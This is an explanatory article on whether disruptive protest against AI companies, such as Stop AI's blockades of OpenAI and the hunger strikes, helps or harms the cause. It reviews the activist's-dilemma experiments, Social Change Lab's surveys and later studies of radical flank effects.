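# Does disruptive protest backfire? The "activist's dilemma" and the dispute over AI protest tactics

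## Who disagrees about disruptive AI protest, and over which tactics?

Disruptive protest is nonviolent protest that obstructs or inconveniences people or organisations, for example by blocking a road or an office door. Campaigners in many causes have argued over whether it wins public support or puts people off, and opponents of advanced AI are now having the same argument among themselves. On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI, a small group that wants to halt AI development, chained shut the front doors of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of them. Police arrested three of the protesters, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*.

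Two lines of research seem to conflict. In 2020, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported experiments in which extreme protest tactics lowered public support for the movements that used them. Tactics that win attention and put pressure on institutions also tend to reduce support for a movement, a problem they called the activist's dilemma. Social Change Lab, a London research group, has published surveys and reviews suggesting that disruptive protest can leave support for a cause intact and raise support for its moderate groups. Most of this evidence comes from causes other than AI.

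### PauseAI and Stop AI

PauseAI is the older of the two groups at the centre of the dispute. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023 and held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. The name comes from an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published that March. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder. PauseAI wants a temporary pause in the training of the most powerful general-purpose AI systems. Its national groups have a good deal of independence. PauseAI describes PauseAI US, led by the former animal welfare activist Holly Elmore, as a distinct entity with its own leadership and approach.

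Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024, after both had spent time in PauseAI. Stop AI demands more than PauseAI does. Its interim leader says in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (KALW, 2025) that it wants a permanent global ban on developing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. But the two men seem to have split from PauseAI over methods. PauseAI US says they started their own group because PauseAI's leaders would not let them take illegal direct action, such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. Elmore told Goldman more bluntly, "I kicked them out." This is PauseAI's account, though nothing Stop AI did afterwards contradicts it. As late as 12 February 2024, PauseAI US and Kirchner, then organising under the name No AGI, ran a lawful protest together outside OpenAI.

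PauseAI US set out its detailed rules for lawful, nonviolent protest in a statement after the security scare that WIRED covered in *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices* in November 2025. Volunteers sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law. Organisers consult the authorities and any security staff on site. They reject signs with words or images that might suggest violence, including blood, and assign one volunteer to keep the pavement clear. The international group, PauseAI, has a less detailed code of conduct for protesters, but it also requires nonviolence, partly on the ground that violence would quickly undermine the message.

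A third group, ControlAI, stays out of the argument over street tactics. It lobbies politicians rather than organising demonstrations, and has persuaded British MPs and peers to sign a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI.

### The tactics in dispute

Marches and rallies are the least contentious tactics. On 28 February 2026, more than 300 people marched from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta, asking the heads of AI companies to publicly back a pause. PauseAI (2026), whose British group organised the march with Pull the Plug and others, called it the largest protest yet to focus specifically on AI. Most AI protests are much smaller. On 20 October 2026, a new nonprofit, Irreplaceable, coordinated rallies across 50 American cities and college campuses, and KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) reported about two dozen people outside OpenAI.

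Next, three people began hunger strikes outside AI companies' offices in September 2025. Reichstadter held his at the San Francisco headquarters of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. He demanded that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, meet him, acknowledge that AI threatens human existence and call for an end to its development. Amodei did not respond. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days because his "body was beginning to shut down", he later told Gazetteer SF (*A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, 2026). Michael Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind in London. He said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that a short PauseAI protest had left him frustrated, and that he thought pressure on a company came from turning up every day and "actually being annoying". In November 2026, 22-year-old Elliot Callender started another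 hunger strike outside Anthropic. He reached his tenth day on 2 December, according to *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026).

Stop AI became known for blockades. By Reichstadter's account, its members repeatedly blocked OpenAI's doors between October 2024 and February 2025. Other groups have since taken up obstruction. On 10 August 2026, more than 30 students occupied the lobby of the Washington building that houses an OpenAI lobbying office, and stayed for two hours until police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry. Wilkins (2026) wrote in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* that the climate group Sunrise Movement and an anti-AI group called QuitGPT organised the protest. Their complaints included jobs, drinking water and corporate money in elections, whereas Stop AI's only concern is extinction.

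Protesters have also interrupted events, and some of their targets were themselves worried about AI. In February 2025 a Stop AI protester jumped on stage at a conference of the effective altruism movement, which funds much of the work on AI safety. The protester called the speaker, who chairs a trust connected with Anthropic, a murderer. That April someone shouted through an event with Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who has warned about the technology's dangers.

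Some of these tactics are civil disobedience, which means openly and nonviolently breaking the law to press a political demand. Civil disobedience and disruptive protest only partly overlap. Heckling a speaker disrupts an event but may break no law, and a hunger strike on a public pavement obstructs nobody. Blockades usually count as both, although the one in February 2025 is a slightly odd example of disruption because it took place on a Saturday, when OpenAI's offices were closed, as KQED noted in *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. Any effect it had must have come mostly from news of the chain and the arrests rather than from lost working time.

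### The prosecution

According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, police told the protesters that they could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused. Prosecutors brought misdemeanour charges against Kirchner, Reichstadter and Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at a San Francisco college for more than 40 years. KQED reported that the three readily admitted blocking the doors and wanted a trial to draw attention to their cause.

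For a while it did. In November 2025 a member of their defence team served a subpoena on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre, which made national news. The court quashed the subpoena in December. By then a judge had issued a warrant for Kirchner, who had missed a hearing, and police had arrested Reichstadter again outside OpenAI for allegedly defying an order to stay away.

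So when the case reached a jury in 2026, Kaufmyn stood trial alone, the first Stop AI member to do so in San Francisco. Her lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses an illegal act committed to prevent a more serious harm. Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher at Berkeley, testified as an expert witness. The jury convicted her on all four counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. The judge then dismissed the business interference count on free-speech grounds, her lawyer told Gazetteer SF (*Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*). Kaufmyn received 14 days in jail, starting on 14 August 2026, which credit for time served would cut to seven. The court also imposed fines and fees, which she could work off through 128 hours of community service, and ordered her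 to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

The District Attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said that the verdict sent "a resounding message" against protesters who endanger public safety. The verdict is weak evidence of public opinion, because jurors decide whether a defendant broke particular laws, and a juror who wanted AI development to stop immediately could still have voted to convict. The trial also did not bring the publicity the defendants had hoped for. Gazetteer SF was the only outlet that answered Stop AI's emailed invitation to a press conference on the opening morning.

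### Threats and violence

PauseAI and Stop AI both reject violence, which is not a form of disruptive protest. News coverage of two episodes has nevertheless linked their names to it.

The first began inside Stop AI in November 2025 when, by the group's account, Kirchner assaulted a fellow member who had refused him access to funds, and made statements renouncing nonviolence. The victim feared he might get a weapon and use it on employees of AI companies. Stop AI expelled him, told the police and alerted security staff at the companies. On the morning of 21 November, members found his home unlocked and empty. That day San Francisco police received an emergency call about a man allegedly making threats near OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI told its staff in the city to stay indoors. An internal message obtained by WIRED described the man as having "expressed interest in causing physical harm to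 OpenAI employees". Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat. No attack followed, and Kirchner was still missing at the time of Kaufmyn's trial.

Stop AI disavowed his actions "in the strongest possible terms". PauseAI US categorically condemned violence and threats of violence, and said it had not worked with Stop AI since that group was founded.

In the second episode, on 10 April 2026, someone threw an incendiary weapon at Altman's home. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, who had allegedly also gone to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to smash its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. He had joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years earlier. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and said that he had posted 34 messages on the server, none explicitly calling for violence, and had held no role in the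 group. Moderators had warned him over one ambiguous message. Stop AI said that he had once asked on its forum whether talk of violence would get him banned, was firmly told yes, and stopped posting. It also announced that it had removed both of its founders in 2025, although Gazetteer SF's report on the opening of the trial still described Reichstadter as affiliated with the group.

People disagreed about how much responsibility the groups bore. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise anxious young followers even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against conflating violent groups with those that seek regulation or a pause. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argued that the attack made nonviolent organising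 more important because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

The episodes also make the effect of the blockades harder to study. A May 2026 survey of Americans' views of AI protesters would have captured reactions to a firebombing as well as to the blockades, and many respondents had probably heard only of the firebombing.

### What "backfire" can mean

Defenders of the blockades usually begin with salience, which is how much attention an issue gets from the public, the media and politicians. Reichstadter told KQED that blocking OpenAI's doors had "gotten attention around the world". But attention is different from approval, and there are at least two kinds of approval. Support for the movement is approval of the protesters, while support for the cause is agreement with their demands. Somebody can think the protesters are a nuisance and still want AI development to pause.

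A movement's radical groups can also raise or lower support for its moderate ones, which researchers call a positive or negative radical flank effect. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that a radical group may raise the salience of a topic so that "all boats rise", or may tarnish the whole movement's image, particularly when people turn to violence. In AI protest, Stop AI is the radical flank and PauseAI the moderate group, though not everyone can tell them apart. PauseAI US vets its signs and repeatedly states that it has nothing to do with Stop AI, which suggests that it expects a negative effect.

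A protest backfires when it leaves support lower than it would have been without the protest. That comparison is hard to make for any single event, and "support" can stand for several things. Applied to the blockade of February 2025, the claim that it backfired could mean any of the following:

- The public came to think less of Stop AI.
- Fewer people favoured a pause or a ban on advanced AI.
- PauseAI and other moderate groups lost support, members or funding because people associated them with the blockade.
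- Company executives, legislators or regulators became less willing to listen. This could happen with no change in public opinion at all, and it matters more to Stop AI than it once did: Kaufmyn said after her sentencing that the group was turning from AI executives to the legislators in San Francisco's City Hall.

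## What did the activist's dilemma experiments find?

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff published their six experiments as *The activist's dilemma* (2020). They preregistered three of them, recording their predictions and planned analysis before collecting data. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total (Dolan, 2020, *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support*). The researchers recruited them across the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Feinberg became interested in the question after protesters blocked his way across a university campus and he struggled to sympathise with them, although he agreed with their cause.

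Researchers randomly assigned participants to read or watch a report of a protest in which the protesters behaved either moderately or extremely. Participants then said how much they supported the movement and whether they would join it at a future event. Because the assignment was random, any reliable difference between the groups' answers must come from the report.

The paper defines an extreme protest action as one that observers see as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both. This category is wide, and the protests in the experiments varied a good deal.

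### The protests and the results

One experiment used a fictional animal rights group at three levels of extremity. In the moderate version, activists marched peacefully outside an animal testing facility. In the extreme versions, they broke in to free the animals. Colin Davis, a cognitive psychologist at the University of Bristol, describes one version in which they drugged a security guard first (Davis (2022), in *'Just Stop Oil's' Tomato Juice on van Gogh*). Activists who broke in won less support than those who marched, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Activist's Dilemma*, which covered the researchers' 2017 working paper.

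The working paper *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2017) also covered Black Lives Matter and protests against Donald Trump. In the Black Lives Matter experiment, the extreme element was purely verbal. All participants read about a march, but only some read a version that included a chant about frying "pigs", meaning police officers, like bacon. Participants who read that version supported the movement less.

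The Trump experiment is closer to what people usually mean by disruptive protest. Participants in the extreme condition watched news coverage of protesters blocking a busy street to stop carloads of Trump supporters from reaching a campaign event. But the reporter also said the blockade was making motorists drive into oncoming traffic, which Özden, in *Why I could be wrong about SoupGate*, describes as "straying into the more violent territory". The experiment also measured support for Trump himself before and after. It rose among people who saw the blockade and hardly changed among those who saw a moderate protest or no protest.

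That result has become the best-known example of a protest helping its target. The Washington Examiner quotes the working paper's statistics for the rise in the blockade group as F(1, 108) = 5.80, p = .018. If the blockade had made no difference to that group, chance would produce a change this large less than 2% of the time. The F statistic converts to a modest effect size (partial eta squared) of about 0.05, so the change accounts for roughly 5% of the relevant variation. The other group showed no clear rise, but that does not establish that the two groups differed. If they were similar in size, the gap between them was only borderline statistically significant.

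The remaining experiments covered abortion and both sides of the gun control debate, according to the Rotman School of Management, where Feinberg works. In one extreme protest, which closely resembles a Stop AI blockade, anti-abortion activists blocked the entrance to a clinic. Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Willer teaches, reports that even conservative participants supported the activists less after reading about it. Liberals likewise became less supportive of the anti-Trump protesters. Willer said he had expected people to defer more to activists on their own side.

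Support for the movement fell in all six experiments. Support for its cause fell in five, largely regardless of participants' ideology or prior views on the issue. The exception was probably abortion, which the Stanford account uses as an example of an issue with a long history of moral debate, on which extreme protest is unlikely to change minds.

### Why support fell

The researchers proposed a chain of reactions. Observers see the action as immoral, typically because it harms people or restricts their freedom. They then feel less emotionally connected to the protesters. This reduces their social identification with the movement, which is their sense of being similar to or connected with the people in it. Support falls because people help groups they feel they belong to.

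Lower identification accompanied lower support in all six experiments. In the last three, the researchers tested the whole chain with a serial mediation analysis, which estimates how much the extreme report raises perceived immorality, how much emotional connection falls as perceived immorality rises, and so on down to support. Multiplying these estimates gives the part of the total effect that runs through the chain. If the product is reliably different from zero, the data fit the proposed mechanism.

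The results may also fit other mechanisms. The researchers randomised only the report, not participants' levels of moral disapproval, connection and identification, so anything else that affects all three could create the links between them. For example, someone who instantly dislikes a group might rate it poorly on every question, and the dislike could cause the moral judgement rather than result from it. To establish that one step causes the next, an experimenter has to change that step separately and see whether the next one changes.

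Davis and his students examined whether disliking protesters leads people to reject their demands. They varied how sympathetically a news report described a protest, which reliably changed how people felt about the protesters but not how much they supported the demands. They found the same result for nonviolent protests about racial justice, abortion rights and climate change, and with British, American and Polish participants. The work was still unpublished when Davis described it.

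If he is right, the 2020 paper's mechanism explains the loss of support for the movement much better than the loss of support for the cause. Davis suggests that protests may harm the cause only when they carry a threat of violence. That would fit the scenarios with the drugged guard and the oncoming traffic. It fits the clinic blockade less well, but abortion may be the one case in which the protest didn't reduce support for the cause.

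### What activists expected

Activists predicted the opposite of what the experiments found. In the last two studies of the 2017 working paper, Feinberg and colleagues found that self-identified political activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they thought these would win popular support. In an exploratory pilot for the 2020 paper, the researchers recruited 121 activists from 2,000 applicants. All but seven were at least "somewhat willing" to take extreme action, and again they expected it to raise support.

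Faunalytics' *Extreme And Effective Aren't The Same*, a summary for animal advocates, reports that the activists who believed most strongly that extreme tactics raise awareness did not believe the tactics would win converts. At least some activists seem to have understood and accepted the trade-off.

### Worse than a march, or worse than no protest?

Of the six experiments, only the anti-Trump one had a control group that saw no protest. The other five compared an extreme protest with a more moderate one. The paper therefore offers limited evidence on whether extreme protest backfires, in the sense of doing worse than no protest at all.

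If a peaceful march raises support, a blockade could raise it less and still do some good. In Germany, *How Confrontational Protest Shapes Public Opinion* reports that people who learned of peaceful climate demonstrations felt more sympathy and support for the movement than a control group did. An American experiment by Dylan Bugden, published in 2020, found that civil disobedience over climate change raised support for the movement compared with no protest, but by less than a peaceful march did. As Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) point out in *Worth the Risk*, the gain came only from Democrats and independents who accepted that humans cause climate change.

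James Özden, the founder of Social Change Lab, raised the problem of the missing control group in October 2022. Two activists from Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, had just thrown soup at the glass over Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*, and critics were circulating the 2020 paper as evidence that the protest had hurt the climate cause. Willer defended the design in messages to him, arguing that campaigners rarely choose between protesting and doing nothing, so the useful comparison is between a moderate protest and an extreme one. This is a good defence of the paper as advice to a group that will protest anyway, but it does not help the critics, most of whom claimed that the soup had left the climate movement worse off.

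### The exposure objection

Özden's other objection concerns the size of the audience. In an experiment, everybody assigned to a condition hears about the protest, so a march and a blockade get equal attention. Outside it, most people never hear about most marches. Clara Vandeweerdt, a political scientist, says in the University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025) that even a large peaceful march has difficulty getting media coverage. Özden therefore proposed multiplying the effect per view by the number of views:

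total change = people reached × average change per person

The figures below are invented. They measure change in points on a support scale, added up over everyone who hears about the protest.

| Protest | People reached | Average change per person | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 100,000 | +0.02 | +2,000 |
| Blockade that slightly raises support | 5,000,000 | +0.005 | +25,000 |
| Blockade that slightly lowers support | 5,000,000 | −0.01 | −50,000 |

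In both blockade rows, people who hear about the blockade end up less supportive, on average, than people who hear about the march. The march would therefore look better in an experiment that compared it only with either blockade. Yet one blockade does more than twelve times as much good as the march, and the other does twenty-five times as much harm as the march does good. With an audience this large, a blockade needs an average effect of only +0.0004 per person to match the march, but if the average effect is negative, a larger audience increases the harm.

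So wider reach helps only if the effect per person is not negative, or if attention is valuable in itself. It might be, because news coverage could bring in a few committed recruits while annoying millions, or push politicians to deal with an issue they had ignored. Davis counted mentions of the word "insulation" in British newspapers and found that they doubled within months after the road-blocking group Insulate Britain began its protests in September 2021, even though readers may have intensely disliked the protesters.

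Özden said he was quite unsure whether the soup protest had helped or hurt, and he accepted that some nonviolent actions are so radical that they only do harm. His formula also simplifies by treating every exposure alike, though the fifth report of a blockade may affect somebody quite differently from the first.

### Does the cause suffer too?

Later experiments have mostly concerned climate protest. In them, disruption fairly consistently makes people think less of the protest or the protesters, but its effect on the cause is much less consistent.

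A University of Pennsylvania survey shows that the answer depends on the question asked. In *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, Patterson and Mann report that researchers asked 1,031 American adults in October 2022 whether actions such as stopping traffic and damaging art affected their support for efforts to address climate change. Of those surveyed, 46% said the actions lowered their support, 13% said they raised it, and 40% said they made no difference. Even among Democrats, more reported a fall (27%) than a rise (21%).

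These answers are self-reports, and the 46% might be exaggerating, since saying "it lowers my support" is an easy way to express disapproval. In an experiment within the same survey, half the participants answered the question about protest before saying whether they believed that burning fossil fuels endangers public health, and half answered it afterwards. The order made no significant difference, which is some evidence that thinking about the protests did not change climate beliefs. But the experiment does not prove that the 46% were exaggerating, because a person can keep believing that fossil fuels are harmful while becoming less keen on action against them.

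Joly and colleagues measured support for the demands directly and addressed a weakness of many earlier experiments, in which the moderate and extreme protests differed in legality, numbers and location all at once. In June 2023 they gave 1,698 people in Germany a fictional report of a climate protest beside the transport ministry in Berlin. In one version the protesters stood in a park next to the building, in another they blocked the adjacent street, and in a third they blocked the street and a driver attacked them. On a scale from 1 to 11, average support for the protesters' actions was 8.0 for the park, 5.9 for the blockade and 5.6 for the blockade with the attack. Support for their demands barely differed between the versions.

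Feelings towards Last Generation, the group best known for such blockades in Germany, did not change either. So people can object to a particular protest without changing their opinion of the group behind it. The researchers suspect that months of heavy coverage had already fixed many participants' views, and nearly a quarter of those who read about the park wrongly remembered a blocked street. Participants could not have had earlier views of a fictional animal rights group. The study also used a convenience sample that was more male and left-leaning than the country, although the main results were similar across subgroups.

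Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes how Jarren Nylund and colleagues adapted the activist's dilemma to climate protest, testing 178 Australian psychology students and then 511 people in Britain. Participants read about either a peaceful rally with placards or a blockade in which activists also spray-painted the property. As in the early part of the 2020 chain, people saw the more extreme activists as more immoral, felt less connected to them, identified with them less and supported their group less. But this did not reduce support for the cause. In the British study, people who read about the extreme protest reported more concern about climate change and stronger intentions to act than those who read about the rally. Nylund suggests that climate change may by now be so widely accepted as urgent that support for action survives dislike of the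 activists. It made no difference whether the activists targeted a fossil fuel company or a shopping centre.

Neither of these experiments had a group that saw no protest. In an experiment in Italy with about 1,000 participants, Elisabetta Mannoni prompted some people to think about climate protests targeting art and gave others no such prompt. Participants could keep a real cash bonus or donate it to an environmental organisation. In *Mona Lisa is not smiling anymore* (2026), Mannoni reports that participants disapproved of the tactic, but that the prompt had no meaningful effect on their environmental attitudes, voting intentions or donations.

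The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a preregistered French experiment, reported in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, which had a control group and a representative sample of 8,001 people. Participants read about a march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. Compared with the control group, those who read about the extreme actions showed less support for the activist group, less willingness to join the climate movement and less support for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. The extreme actions therefore backfired against both the movement and its cause, and the losses were larger for more extreme actions. The French sample was nearly five times as large as the German one, so the experiment could detect smaller losses, which may partly explain the disagreement.

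Another part of the explanation may be that "the cause" can mean the salience of an issue, general concern about it, or support for a specific demand. Vandeweerdt compared people who had read a news article about a disruptive climate protest with people who had read none. Readers were 10 to 19 percent more likely to name climate change as a major issue, but their general concern about it stayed the same. Danes who read about activists blocking a road to oppose new motorways became more favourable to new motorways.

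*Public Support for Pro-environment and Environment-Critical Movements* (De Kleer, De Vries and van Teutem, 2025) describes a Dutch experiment with 2,528 participants. Disruption generally lowered support for protesters, but farmers got more support than climate activists for the same actions.

Most of these experiments depend on one or two reports that the researchers wrote or chose. A later British trial avoided that problem by drawing 100 articles at random from two years of mainstream coverage of disruptive environmental protests, with widely read articles more likely to be selected. In *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, Vandeweerdt gives preliminary results for 2,573 people who read one article and 649 who read none. Support for three environmental policies rose by 3%, from a baseline of 47%, while the share of people who saw themselves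 as environmentalists fell by 5%, from 54%. The fall in identity is roughly what the 2020 paper would predict, and people whose environmentalist identity weakened more gained less in policy support.

These are small effects from reading a single article, and repeated exposure could strengthen or erase them. The researchers leaned towards thinking that the protests had done more good than harm, and informally polled twelve colleagues in the field. Six leaned towards agreeing that the gain in policy support mattered more than the loss of identity, one thought the opposite, and five said it was too uncertain to judge.

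## What has Social Change Lab found about radical groups and protest outcomes?

Social Change Lab studies whether protest movements succeed and what helps them do so. Its founder, James Özden, had previously worked in disruptive climate groups, and much of its early research was about Just Stop Oil, which wanted the British government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. Social Change Lab describes some of its 2022 polling as work "for Just Stop Oil", and it knew in advance when the group would blockade a motorway that November. These ties let the researchers survey people before a protest began, which outsiders can rarely do. They also gave the researchers a reason to hope for a particular answer, although the researchers preregistered their analyses and published their data.

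### The April 2022 surveys

In April 2022, Just Stop Oil and an older climate group, Extinction Rebellion, blockaded refineries and oil depots and glued themselves to government buildings. Social Change Lab had the polling company YouGov survey about 2,000 people on 29 March, before the protests, another 2,000 on 9 April, and a third sample on 19 April, when most of the protests were over. Each sample was nationally representative, and very few people were surveyed twice.

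The table gives the change between the first survey and the last, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

| Measure | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part in climate activism | +0.07 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| Support for Just Stop Oil's policy goals | +0.04 | −0.03 to 0.10 |
| Awareness that fossil fuels drive climate change | +0.02 | −0.04 to 0.08 |
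| Concern about climate change | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.06 |
| Opposition to Just Stop Oil's goals | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.05 |

The second row matters most for the backfire question. Its interval includes at most a tiny fall in support for the cause, even though 56% of people in the last survey opposed the protests and only 18% supported them.

The share of people willing to take part in some form of climate activism rose from 8.7% to 11.3%. The change in average willingness had a p-value of 0.02, but this rose to 0.09 after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes, so they called the evidence weak. People became more willing to talk about climate change, contact their MP or attend a legal protest, but not significantly more willing to donate, volunteer or commit civil disobedience.

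A major UN climate report and a British energy strategy both came out between the first and second surveys. Willingness to contact an MP rose in the same interval, and Social Change Lab accepted that it could not separate the protests' effect from that of the other events. Willingness to talk about climate change rose later, when the researchers knew of no comparable event. The war in Ukraine also crowded the protests out of the news. British Google searches for Just Stop Oil peaked at 3% of Extinction Rebellion's highest level, and 38% of people in the last survey had heard nothing about the protests, so the protests had little chance to change national opinion in either direction.

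Even so, these surveys are better evidence about backfire than polls that ask people to predict it. Three weeks into Insulate Britain's motorway blockades in 2021, YouGov found that many Britons expected the tactic to turn people against the group's aims. Those respondents were predicting how other people would react, and they may have been wrong.

One reader suggested that a few days was too soon for a backlash to appear. Özden replied that there should have been some sign of it at the height of the disruption, but agreed that the surveys would have missed one that developed weeks later. Social Change Lab's studies of animal rights protest point to the opposite pattern, in which support falls at first and the losses later fade. Those studies cover only one cause, but if the pattern is typical, surveys taken straight after a protest are more likely to exaggerate lasting harm than to miss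 it.

### The M25 blockade and Friends of the Earth

From 7 to 11 November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing the gantries above it, often with only one or two people on each. This time Social Change Lab surveyed the same people before and after the protests, to find out whether their attitudes to Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, had changed. YouGov questioned 1,741 people on 4 November and reached 1,415 of them again between 14 and 21 November.

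Average support for Friends of the Earth rose from 4.35 to 4.41, and identification with it from 3.98 to 4.06. The share of people who supported it rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Support for climate policies rose more, from 4.28 to 4.49, but Social Change Lab attributed that mainly to COP27, the UN climate summit held from 6 to 18 November.

Because of the summit, the overall rises are weak evidence of the blockade's effect. The main analysis instead compared people by how much their awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown. Those with larger increases in awareness also tended to have larger increases in identification with Friends of the Earth (regression estimate 0.14, standard error 0.05, p = 0.004) and in support for it (0.09, standard error 0.03, p = 0.007). The estimate for climate policies was −0.05 (standard error 0.04, p = 0.19), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

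These effects are small. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points. If the estimates are in points on the survey's own scales, that increase would account for a gain of about 0.02 points in support for Friends of the Earth, or a third of the total rise in support. People with greater awareness also did not become more willing to sign a petition, donate or attend an event for Friends of the Earth.

There were also hints of polarisation. People who were more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to support climate policies less if they identified little with Friends of the Earth, and more if they identified with it strongly. This pattern was clear when the researchers compared people with different overall levels of awareness (p < 0.001), but not when they looked at changes over the fortnight (p = 0.14). The second comparison is better evidence of the blockade's effect, because people who follow climate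 groups closely differ in many other ways from those who don't.

Social Change Lab suspected that the target mattered because of its April surveys, taken when activists were mostly blocking oil sites. Those surveys had shown a rise in willingness to act and no sign of a drop in policy support. But the two studies differed in too many ways to show that the target mattered, and in the experiments that Anthropocene described, the choice of target made no difference.

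### Did the blockade cause the change?

Surveying the same people twice removes the influence of anything about them that stays constant, such as a long-standing concern about the climate. But it does not remove the influence of other things that changed during the same two weeks. To do that, the researchers would have needed a control group of similar people who heard the same news, including about the summit, but not about the blockade, and no such group existed because the blockade was national news.

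People were not randomly assigned to become more aware of Just Stop Oil, so comparing those whose awareness grew a lot with those whose awareness grew little can't rule out other explanations. For example, if COP27 led some people to read more environmental news, they would have come across Just Stop Oil more often and might also have warmed to Friends of the Earth, without either change causing the other.

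Social Change Lab responds that a general rise in climate interest should have raised support for climate policies among the same people, but this support did not rise. The argument is reasonable and makes the summit a less likely explanation. It is weaker against explanations specific to environmental groups. For instance, taking the first survey may have prompted some people to notice both groups' names in the news.

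After the blockade, 92% of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil. A commenter named Sanjay suspected that some of them only wanted to seem well informed, and that such people might also say they supported a respectable environmental charity. Özden agreed that the figure was too high, and said that around 60% of respondents in the same survey had claimed to know of fictional organisations. He was less worried about the main result because the questionnaire had briefly described both groups, so respondents knew that Just Stop Oil was the more disruptive one.

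That addresses the possibility that people did not know what Just Stop Oil did, but not the possibility that the awareness question partly measured a wish to look knowledgeable. The descriptions may also have helped create the effect. Social Change Lab acknowledged that presenting the two groups one after the other could make the contrast between them starker than in ordinary life.

A version of the study appeared in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024. Social Change Lab's Sam Nadel later wrote in the Big Issue that knowing about the protest had "made people more likely" to back Friends of the Earth. That causal claim is stronger than the study's design supports, because the data show only a correlation between knowing about the protest and backing the group. A positive radical flank effect is one plausible explanation.

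### How a moderate group can gain when a radical one loses

Experiments can establish cause more firmly. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested the effect on 2,772 Americans. Willer and Feinberg also co-wrote the activist's dilemma paper, so the same two researchers have produced leading evidence for both sides of the argument about disruption.

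Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers varied the first group's agenda and tactics separately, making each either moderate or radical. The second group was always the same moderate one. In the animal rights experiment, the radical tactics included blocking traffic and office entrances, dousing streets and meat lorries with blood and entrails, and in some cases advocating violence. In the climate experiment, activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

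Radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them. In the animal rights experiment, that support fell from 3.94 to 2.99 on a seven-point scale, which is consistent with the 2020 paper. But people who had first read about radical tactics supported the moderate group more, at 5.25 versus 5.01. In the climate experiment, support for the moderate group was 73 versus 69 on a 100-point scale, and willingness to act for it was 53 versus 49.

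Simpson and colleagues explain this as a contrast effect. After reading about a group that throws stones and bottles, people see a group that lobbies and holds peaceful demonstrations as less radical. They identify with it more and so support it more. A radical agenda had little or no such effect, perhaps because people judge what a group is like more by its actions than by its stated aims.

The two papers are compatible because the 2020 experiments measured support for the protesters participants had read about, while these experiments measured support for a more moderate group. An extreme protest can make its organisers less popular while making moderate groups in the same movement more popular. In the animal rights experiment, however, the radical group lost about four times as much support as the moderate one gained.

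The papers agree less about whether radical tactics reduce support for the cause itself. Support for the cause fell in five of the six experiments in 2020, but Simpson and colleagues found no sign that radical tactics reduced support for climate policies or broader animal rights aims. Their participants had all read about a moderate group as well, which may have reminded them that the radicals were not the only people behind the cause.

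The design also favours a positive result. Participants encountered the two groups in quick succession, which encourages comparison. The researchers suggest that if weeks had passed, dislike of the radicals might have worsened people's view of the whole movement. Opponents can encourage this by insisting that the groups are the same, and moderates can resist it by publicly distancing themselves from the radicals. The experiments also used a movement with two moderate groups as the comparison, so they do not show that a moderate group does better alongside a radical group than alone.

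The French experiment, with 8,001 participants, did not reproduce the effect. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports that extreme tactics did not benefit a more moderate climate group. The result is a serious counterexample because the sample was nearly three times the size of the two American samples combined.

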